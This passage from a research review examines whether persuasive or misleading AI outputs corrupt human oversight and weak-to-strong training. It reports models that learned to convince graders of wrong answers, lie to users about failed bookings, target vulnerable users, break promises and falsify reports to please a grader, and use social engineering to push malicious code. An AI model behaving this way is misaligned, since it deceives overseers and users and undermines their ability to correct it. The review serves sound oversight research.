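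They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether training made those wrong answers more convincing. If they had become as convincing as in the original experiment, people would accept a wrong answer on about 20 questions in every 100, compared with about 24 before training. People would be misled less often because the model would give fewer wrong answers, even though each one would be more likely to convince them.

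The original authors replied in the same post. They say the graders' flaws were part of the design, since real raters often lack the time to check a long text. They did not instruct or train the models to deceive people, or explicitly reward them for it. They also say shortened inputs are common outside the largest AI companies, though they accept that people may disagree about where "unintended" deception begins. The point about the graders is reasonable, because raters do approve claims they have not checked. The shortened stories are harder to defend, since any developer would want the model to have the information it needs. The paper mentioned neither choice, yet described its training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

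The criticism does not undermine the evaluators' verdicts, because the evaluators had the full passages. Text that a model learned to write for a badly informed grader also fooled better-informed people who had played no part in training. But the criticism does mean that the size of the effect can't be used to predict what ordinary RLHF would do, at least for reading tasks. Models of that size and age would be a poor guide to current ones anyway.

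The experiment is also a real case of labels collected in advance losing their protection once they are used to build a reward model. Khan and colleagues' judges had finished their work before this training began, but the new model trained against a reward model built from their verdicts and learned to mislead other people.

### Solutions trained to fool a small model

If the same text misleads both small models and people, researchers could use the models to find out what would mislead people. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that the same text does mislead both, at least in grade-school mathematics. The paper comes from the OpenAI project that ran the experiment Leike described, in which solutions became harder for people to judge when training rewarded only correctness.

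To counter that, the team trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. The large model earned the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when it played a "helpful" role, and with a wrong one when it played a "sneaky" role. At the start of each new round, the researchers used an answer key to train a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

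Early sneaky solutions often rambled or contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones could hide a single mistake in otherwise tidy work. In one later example, two roommates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

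In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell from round to round. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have counteracted it. The main study gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution but did not include the sneaky ones. It found that people judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately.

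The researchers rewarded the sneaky role for being wrong, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training leads to deception. It suggests that what convinces a small model tends to convince a hurried person too, which was much less true of the opinions on ChangeMyView. The verifiers also became harder to fool over the rounds, unlike the frozen judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But training them to resist required an answer key, which overseers of more capable systems often won't have.

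### Training on approval from users

Developers can also collect approval from a model's users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users.

In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim the booking had gone through or to discourage the user from traveling. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often tried to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

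In a therapy scenario, the researchers made only 2% of users reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

Williams and colleagues expect hired raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can learn only what works on raters in general. The exception is a rater who talks with the model before rating it, since the conversation may reveal what that person responds to.

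The simulation shows what training on exploitable feedback does, but not how much such feedback real people give. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues to support their own results. Carroll, who worked on the simulation, later co-wrote the re-examination that weakened that support. The re-examination still accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and says that training on user feedback has already caused this in a real product.

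The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

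Later the same week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. If a company both trains and tests a model on approval, its tests may miss the same faults that its training did.

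This evidence comes from real users, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed. The fault also isn't strictly false acceptance, since much of what users approved was encouragement rather than a checkable answer. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, so people can notice such a change across many conversations even if individual users reward it.

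### Models that follow their grader

A model can learn phrases that win approval without representing a grader. It might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

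The strategy is hard to detect because, when the grader and developers agree, a model that pleases its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

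In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
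| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Choices among those three changed comparatively little, so a general improvement in absorbing documents would not easily explain the trend.

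The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic system, so the study doesn't measure persuasion of people. It still matters for human overseers because a model that acts on beliefs about its grader could adapt to a new grader without first learning by trial and error what that grader will accept. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to pursue what looks correct over what is correct when its grader is flawed.

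Following the grader can also make a model more honest. The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An overseer who reliably caught misleading answers might therefore get very good behavior from such a model, but that behavior could disappear on work the model expected nobody to check.

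## How far findings on AI persuasion apply to overseers

A model that has learned to argue for wrong answers harms oversight only if people believe it. By 2026, AI models were changing people's minds more effectively than champion debaters. But most of the research measures opinions on politics or conspiracy theories, and the participants weren't reviewing anyone's work. One experiment comes much closer to oversight, because its questions had right answers and participants earned money for finding them.

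### Quiz takers who heard one side

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. Of the participants, 180 worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

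| Persuader | Answer it argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer | Accuracy | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Claude | Right | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person | Right | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Wrong | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Person | Wrong | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

(The third and fourth columns don't match exactly, perhaps because the forecasts had no settled answer during the quiz.)

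The debate studies could not show cleanly whether a lone advocate for a wrong answer causes errors. In this study, everyone answered questions from the same pool, and the advocate clearly did. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 45% of the time, compared with 30% when they worked alone. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%.

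Arguments for right answers also prevented errors, so the overall effect depends on how often the persuader is right. If Claude argues for the right answer on a share $a$ of the questions, accuracy is

$$82.4\,a + 55.1\,(1-a).$$

This equals 70.2%, the accuracy of people working alone, when $a$ is about 0.55. If Claude were right 80% of the time, quiz takers would reach about 77%, but they would still accept 45% of the wrong answers put to them instead of 30%. An overseer can therefore become more accurate and easier to fool at the same time, as some of the model judges did on the abstract puzzles.

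By the same calculation, persuasion at these rates would bring a supervisor down from 70% to 60%, as in the earlier example, only if Claude argued for the wrong answer about 82% of the time. A drop that large seems likely only on tasks that the model nearly always gets wrong. The rates would probably change with the persuader's record, however, since people have more reason to follow an advisor who is usually right.

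### Persuasion by volume

Newer models are better persuaders than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run by a team from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes. After coaching that included practice against the AI, they managed 9.7.

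The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

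The claims did not have to be true to change opinions. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Persuasion through many claims is a more awkward problem for overseers than flattery or the rhetorical tricks that swayed some debate judges, because a careful overseer would ask for a dense, detailed explanation.

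Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether truth gives a persuader an advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Nearly 4,000 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, and the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Truth did give an advantage in producing very large changes in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, and in 7% of those who heard the case for it.

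When told to use only accurate claims, GPT-4o could still lower belief by 11 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because in about 15% of the conversations it did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept nearly two-thirds of its usual effect by selecting true but misleading facts. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

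Developers could give the same instruction to a model whose work they are reviewing. It would help less if training had rewarded the model for misleading its graders, and not at all if the model were mistaken, because the instruction would give it no reason to drop the claims supporting its wrong answer.

### The missing effects outside the laboratory

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and their opinions shifted by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey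 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

Several essays from 2026 reach a similar view from real-world evidence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one US midterm campaign replied to a canvassing chatbot. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and lost badly. That is weak evidence, since advertisements are not conversations and many other factors decide an election.

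In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to this poor record than to the experiments. Linch estimates that, across everything from diplomacy to writing books, AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional. The essay describes one exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on the ChangeMyView forum, where it seems to have done better than about 98% of users.

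That exception fits the explanation most of these writers favor, that the difficulty is getting people to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. Voters can delete a chatbot's text message, but people who post on ChangeMyView have asked for a reply and read it.

Overseers have to read what they review, so the main reason for doubting the laboratory results does not apply to them. Their position is closer to the field experiment's single open conversation than to its eight weeks of hints. It still differs from that conversation, in some ways that make the effect larger and others that make it smaller.

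### Opinions and checkable answers

Of the people who began by opposing a policy proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. These figures are needed because a shift of 13 points on a scale of agreement need not change anyone's verdict. Someone who moves from 30 to 43 still disagrees.

Right answers should be easier to defend than opinions, since a false claim can conflict with something the overseer knows. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this protection exists but is uneven. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, getting about half of them right, and then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer.

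When the students had been unsure, with an average confidence of 21%, they adopted the assistant's answer 79% of the time, and no more often when it was true than when it was false. On the first question each student discussed, which was always one they had felt confident about, the assistant succeeded 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued against it. So the students could partly tell good arguments from bad ones on subjects they thought they understood, but they showed no such ability when they were unsure. Overseers will often be less sure when the model is more capable than they are.

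Being confident in a right answer did not reliably protect students either. In a further experiment, the assistant argued against correct answers that students had given with an average confidence of 95%, and it persuaded 42% of the students to abandon their answer. These students could not look anything up, and in the first experiment the conversations lasted little more than a minute. A programmer who can run the code has a much better chance of resisting a bad argument, so the results apply more closely to tasks where the overseer cannot test anything.

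### One conversation and months of work

The effects of a single conversation fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured five to ten months later. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

The fading of persuasion matters a lot for elections but very little for labels, because a rater submits a verdict minutes after reading the answer, and the verdict goes into the training data whether or not the rater would still agree with it later. Fading does make it less likely that one persuasive answer permanently lowers an overseer's standards. Months of such answers might lower them, but the eight weeks of covert persuasion had very little effect, at least on people's politics.

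Long contact also gives an overseer time to learn how reliable a model is. In the quiz study, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and then lost about a point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The share of Claude's advice that quiz takers followed dropped from 73% to 61% after they had kept a right answer, with at least 80% confidence, while Claude argued against it.

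This kind of learning requires evidence that the model was wrong. Jones and colleagues had the assistant argue for four right answers in a row or for four wrong ones, before it argued against the answer that the student was sure of. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many gave up their right answer at the end:

| Feedback | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers from the assistant |
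|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students trusted the assistant about as much as they should have. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably protect them, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

Real overseers are likely to get feedback on easy tasks, where they can check the results, and none on hard ones. If a model does well on the easy tasks, overseers will come to trust it and will extend that trust to the hard ones. The 67% in the table, the highest of the four figures, comes from this situation, in which a good record preceded a false argument. Months of good work could therefore leave an overseer easier to mislead than someone new to the model, even if nothing was wrong with how the overseer learned.

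### Volunteers and trained raters

None of these experiments tested people who review AI output for a living. Money alone does not seem to be enough protection, because the quiz takers had a financial reason to answer correctly and still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers Claude argued for.

Training might protect people better than a plain warning, which may be too weak. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a small amount of training helped people resist political persuasion by AI. Costello and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its success in talking them out of conspiracy theories. That result would be more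 worrying if the AI had been arguing for something false, since a warning should not stop people from being persuaded of the truth.

People's habits with chatbots may also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated a matter of taste, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in objecting because they did not think an AI's position could change.

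Overseers have a different reason to object, because their job is to find faults and they don't need to persuade the model. Training raters to write down their objections before giving a verdict might largely eliminate the passivity that Tomaino describes, but no one has tested this directly with professional raters.

### Arguments that overseers can avoid

Overseers have to read the work, but they do not always have to read the argument for it. Someone grading a final answer can ignore the explanation, and someone reviewing a program can run it before reading the notes.

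The format of the argument also makes a large difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. Jones and colleagues found that conversations led 42% of students to give up answers they were sure of, while a bare hint that named the assistant's answer led only 17% to do so. In RLHF, raters usually read a finished response, so the results for live conversations probably overstate how much a model could sway them. Raters who question the model before deciding work in conditions closer to those of the experiments.

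Word limits would help somewhat. Holding the AI to human length and pace cut its 14-point effect by about 4 points. However, the experiment didn't separate the contribution of shorter messages from that of slower ones, and only shorter messages would help raters who read at their own speed.

In nearly all of these studies, researchers told the model to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models shifted people's political choices when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The experiments therefore measure how well a model can persuade an overseer if it tries. A model reviewing its own work might well not try, unless training on approval had pushed it to.

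Models sometimes try to persuade people without being told to. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model working on a cybersecurity challenge that summer went beyond its task. It used social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, so the model was trying to persuade an overseer during ordinary review.

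### Flawed work that nobody defends

Live oversight differs from labeling in advance in ways other than persuasion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python build small programs with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct on a third of the tasks. On another third, it failed the checks that came with the task, which made the fault obvious. On the rest, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements, which made the defect silent. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent did not argue for its code in any of the three conditions.

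Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and left the other 43 (61%) in the programs they handed in. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about half as long on the defects they missed as on the ones they fixed (5.8 minutes against 10.8). Skill helped, as advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but each group had only a handful of people.

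Feedback may have helped too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had really performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

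No argument caused these false acceptances. Some were probably plain mistakes, and others happened because finished code that had passed its checks looked reassuring. A frozen labeler never sees such code. If researchers put human reviewers into a weak-to-strong experiment and the labels got worse, they could easily blame persuasion for errors caused by plausible-looking work that came with no argument.

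The remedies would differ as well. Withholding the agent's explanations would not have helped with any of the 43 programs, whereas a stricter set of checks could have exposed the defects. It is unclear how much a defense from the agent would add. It might reassure people who were about to look more closely, or it might mention the requirement that the code had missed.

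## Whether the student learns the errors that persuasion causes

An overseer's wrong verdicts harm the trained model only if they change what it learns. Students in weak-to-strong experiments avoid copying many of their supervisors' mistakes, and they might also avoid copying the ones that persuasion causes. Whether they do depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the mistakes follow a rule that the student can represent, the student can learn that rule.

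### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two supervisors each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right. 400 of the answers sound confident, and half of those are wrong. The careless supervisor makes 200 mistakes at random. The persuadable supervisor accepts every answer that sounds confident and judges the others perfectly, so it also makes 200 mistakes, and both supervisors are 80% accurate.

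| Kind of answer | Number | Share the careless supervisor accepts | Share the persuadable supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sounds confident | 200 | 80% | 100% |
| Right, sounds unsure | 300 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong, sounds confident | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong, sounds unsure | 300 | 20% | 0% |

A student might be able to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly if it were trained on true labels. Here, nothing marks the mistaken labels, so the best it can do is predict the usual label for each kind of answer. With the careless supervisor, the usual label is the true one in every row, so the student ends up 100% accurate, a PGR of 1. The persuadable supervisor's labels match the true verdicts only 80% of the time, but they always match the rule "accept anything that is right or sounds confident". Training favors that rule, so the student stays at 80% accuracy, a PGR of 0.

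Real persuasion works only some of the time. Suppose a group of raters accepts a certain share of the confident wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, and the student cannot tell which of these answers they will accept. It then learns the majority verdict:

| Share of confident wrong answers that raters accept | Raters' accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 91% | 100% | 1 |
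| 65% | 87% | 80% | −0.54 |

The student corrects its raters' errors if they accept fewer than half of the confident wrong answers. If they accept more than half, the student accepts every confident wrong answer, including those the raters caught, and ends up less accurate than they are. Earlier sections reported rates on both sides of 50%. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer about 45% of the time when Claude argued for it, and evaluators accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong reading answers from models trained to win approval. But the 45% is an average, and it could mean that some arguments fool nearly everyone and others almost nobody. A student that could tell these arguments apart would learn to accept the ones that fool nearly everyone.

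The 50% threshold matters less if the student becomes a reward model, because another model then trains on its scores rather than its yes-or-no verdicts. If confident wrong answers score 0.45 and unsure ones score 0, training rewards the new model for sounding confident, even though the student would reject both kinds of answer.

### How much students copied in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. With plain training, the students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. On the language tasks, many students improved at first and then began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment, which required the true answers to identify, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over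 training to the end. The auxiliary confidence loss worked mainly by reducing how much students copied the supervisor's errors.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They don't expect this to hold for human errors, so they list imitation among the limits of their set-up.

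In one experiment with artificial labels, they used the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. The supervisors were simple classifiers that could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random, and students trained on those became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student removed the added errors but ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

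Human labels probably resemble this last mixture, since raters make individual mistakes and many also share the same weaknesses. A student trained on these labels would then correct the individual mistakes but still learn the errors that come from shared weaknesses.

Another test used six sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and PGR varied widely between them. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a small model's real mistakes. Length can also sway human raters, but these labels were wrong on long questions and did not favor long answers.

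In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the weak supervisor's verdict, so that the student could copy it without effort. Almost all of the improvement disappeared:

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

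The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but on average the best-known remedy failed when copying was this easy.

The student probably learns errors caused by persuasion more easily than a small model's mistakes, but less easily than a verdict written into the question. A small model's mistakes come from its weights, which the student never sees. An argument that misleads a rater is often part of the text the student trains on, as when a reward model learns from whole responses. The student can then connect the argument with the verdict. Where the task allows, developers could train the student on only the question and the bare answer. Many of the same errors would then look more like noise, because the student's input would not include their cause.

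### Errors that a student can represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that explains why errors that are hard to copy do less harm. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, and let $w$, $s$ and $t$ stand for the supervisor, the student and the truth. Then

$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w).$$

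The last term, the misfit, is how far the student remains from the labels after training on them. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

The two supervisors in the example both have a squared error of 0.20, counting "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The careless supervisor's student gives right answers a 0.8 probability of being right and wrong answers a 0.2 probability. Its misfit is 0.16, so its error is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. The persuadable supervisor's student fits every label, so its misfit is 0 and its error stays at 0.20.

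The theorem assumes that training minimizes squared error over unlimited data, and that some function available to the student matches the truth exactly. The available functions must also form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is itself available. This condition holds when training changes only the network's last, linear layer. A second version of the theorem allows limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. But full fine-tuning of a language model on yes-or-no questions does not meet these conditions, so the formula is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the size of the effect.

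A developer can measure misfit without an answer key, which makes it a tempting way to check whether a student has outgrown its raters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this check can fail. They drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth. In their simplest case, the student's error is

$$A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error it would have with true labels, $e$ is the supervisor's error and $Pe$ is the part of that error that the student can represent. The student inherits that part in full and filters out the rest.

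In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best teacher, and a persuadable expert might teach a student less well than a less accurate overseer whose mistakes follow no pattern the student can represent.

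Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical questions, supervisor labels and trained students, but different true answers. The student does better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Telling them apart requires some reliable labels, because comparing the supervisor's labels with the student's predictions gives the same result in both, however much unlabeled data there is. These results cover linear learners with squared loss, not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. But a language model can plausibly represent tone, length and claims of authority, so errors that follow these cues are the kind the theory predicts a student will inherit.

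### A student that predicts the overseer

A strong model might not need a simple cue such as tone if it can predict what a person would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this danger with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, learns from human labels to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. One possible reporter, the direct translator, uses the system's information about the theft and answers no. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers yes.

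If people label only the cases they understand, the honest reporter and the human simulator both match every label, so training does not clearly favor the honest one. If people make systematic mistakes, the human simulator has the advantage because it can copy them. Persuasion causes such mistakes. When a convincing argument leads an overseer to accept a wrong answer, a student that predicts the overseer's reaction matches the label better than one that reports the truth.

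The student may not have to learn from scratch which errors persuasion causes. Christiano and colleagues point out that a powerful predictor already needs a good model of human behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. The test in which Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into the question imitates this result, because it gives the student a perfect prediction of its supervisor.

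Even a very small number of mistakes could be enough for the student to learn them. Christiano and colleagues reason that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, training can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The people in the persuasion experiments accepted wrong answers thousands of times more often than that. But Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, and students in the 2023 experiments became more accurate than their labels, which were wrong far more often than that threshold allows. Those students found their supervisors' errors hard to imitate, so their success does not show what would happen with a student that predicts people well.

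Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about handling bad labels and worry more about the tie that remains even when the labels are perfect. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. Both ideas suit rare mistakes better than common mistakes that people make confidently.

### How well models predict what convinces people

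So far, language models are poor at predicting persuasion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then simulated each person from a profile that included the person's starting opinion. Five of the six showed no systematic bias in predicting people's final opinions, but they still made sizable errors about individuals.

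The models' rankings of how convincing comments were had almost no correlation with people's rankings (−0.036 to 0.020, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The models' simulated opinions also changed more often than people's opinions did, but by smaller amounts. The models failed altogether without people's real starting opinions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) similarly compared models' guesses at people's initial beliefs with the real ones, one to one, and found a correlation of at most 0.31.

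*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a more structured approach that looks more promising, a simulator that tracks a person's beliefs through a conversation. A language model rated its conversations 81.3 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real ones and 64.7 for an ordinary model playing the person. The simulators differed little in how well they predicted people's final opinions, and the researchers treat those differences as a pilot result.

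These studies make an accurate human simulator seem unlikely for now, but they tested models that had no training on the people whose opinions they predicted. A weak-to-strong student trains on many of its overseers' verdicts. It also doesn't need to predict each overseer, because a rough prediction of what convinces most of them would be enough to copy their shared mistakes. Opinions on topics like universal basic income may also be harder to predict than whether a hurried rater will accept a tidy but wrong proof.

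### Reasons a student might still learn the truth

Pohl and colleagues' participants also disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing. If the same is true of overseers, many of the errors that persuasion causes will differ from rater to rater, and a student trained on many raters' labels can average them out. The gain from pooling judges' verdicts in the AI debates on short stories supports this. However, those judges heard both sides, and a one-sided argument might mislead people more uniformly.

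The truth may also be a more natural concept for a model to learn than what people would believe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label data with no outside labels. Their method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on true ones for checking grade-school mathematics and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant, because a model could have found a coherent set of labels by following what people tend to believe, but did not.

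But bad human labels sometimes held a model back even when it could do the task well. In another test by Wen and colleagues, models had to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man. The model's own labels led to 80% accuracy, as good as true labels. Five people scored 60% on the test questions and 53.8% on the 48 examples they labeled for training. Prompting the model with those examples did not bring out its full ability. Labels this close to chance contain little information, so the result is weak evidence about better overseers, and nobody had tried to persuade these labelers.

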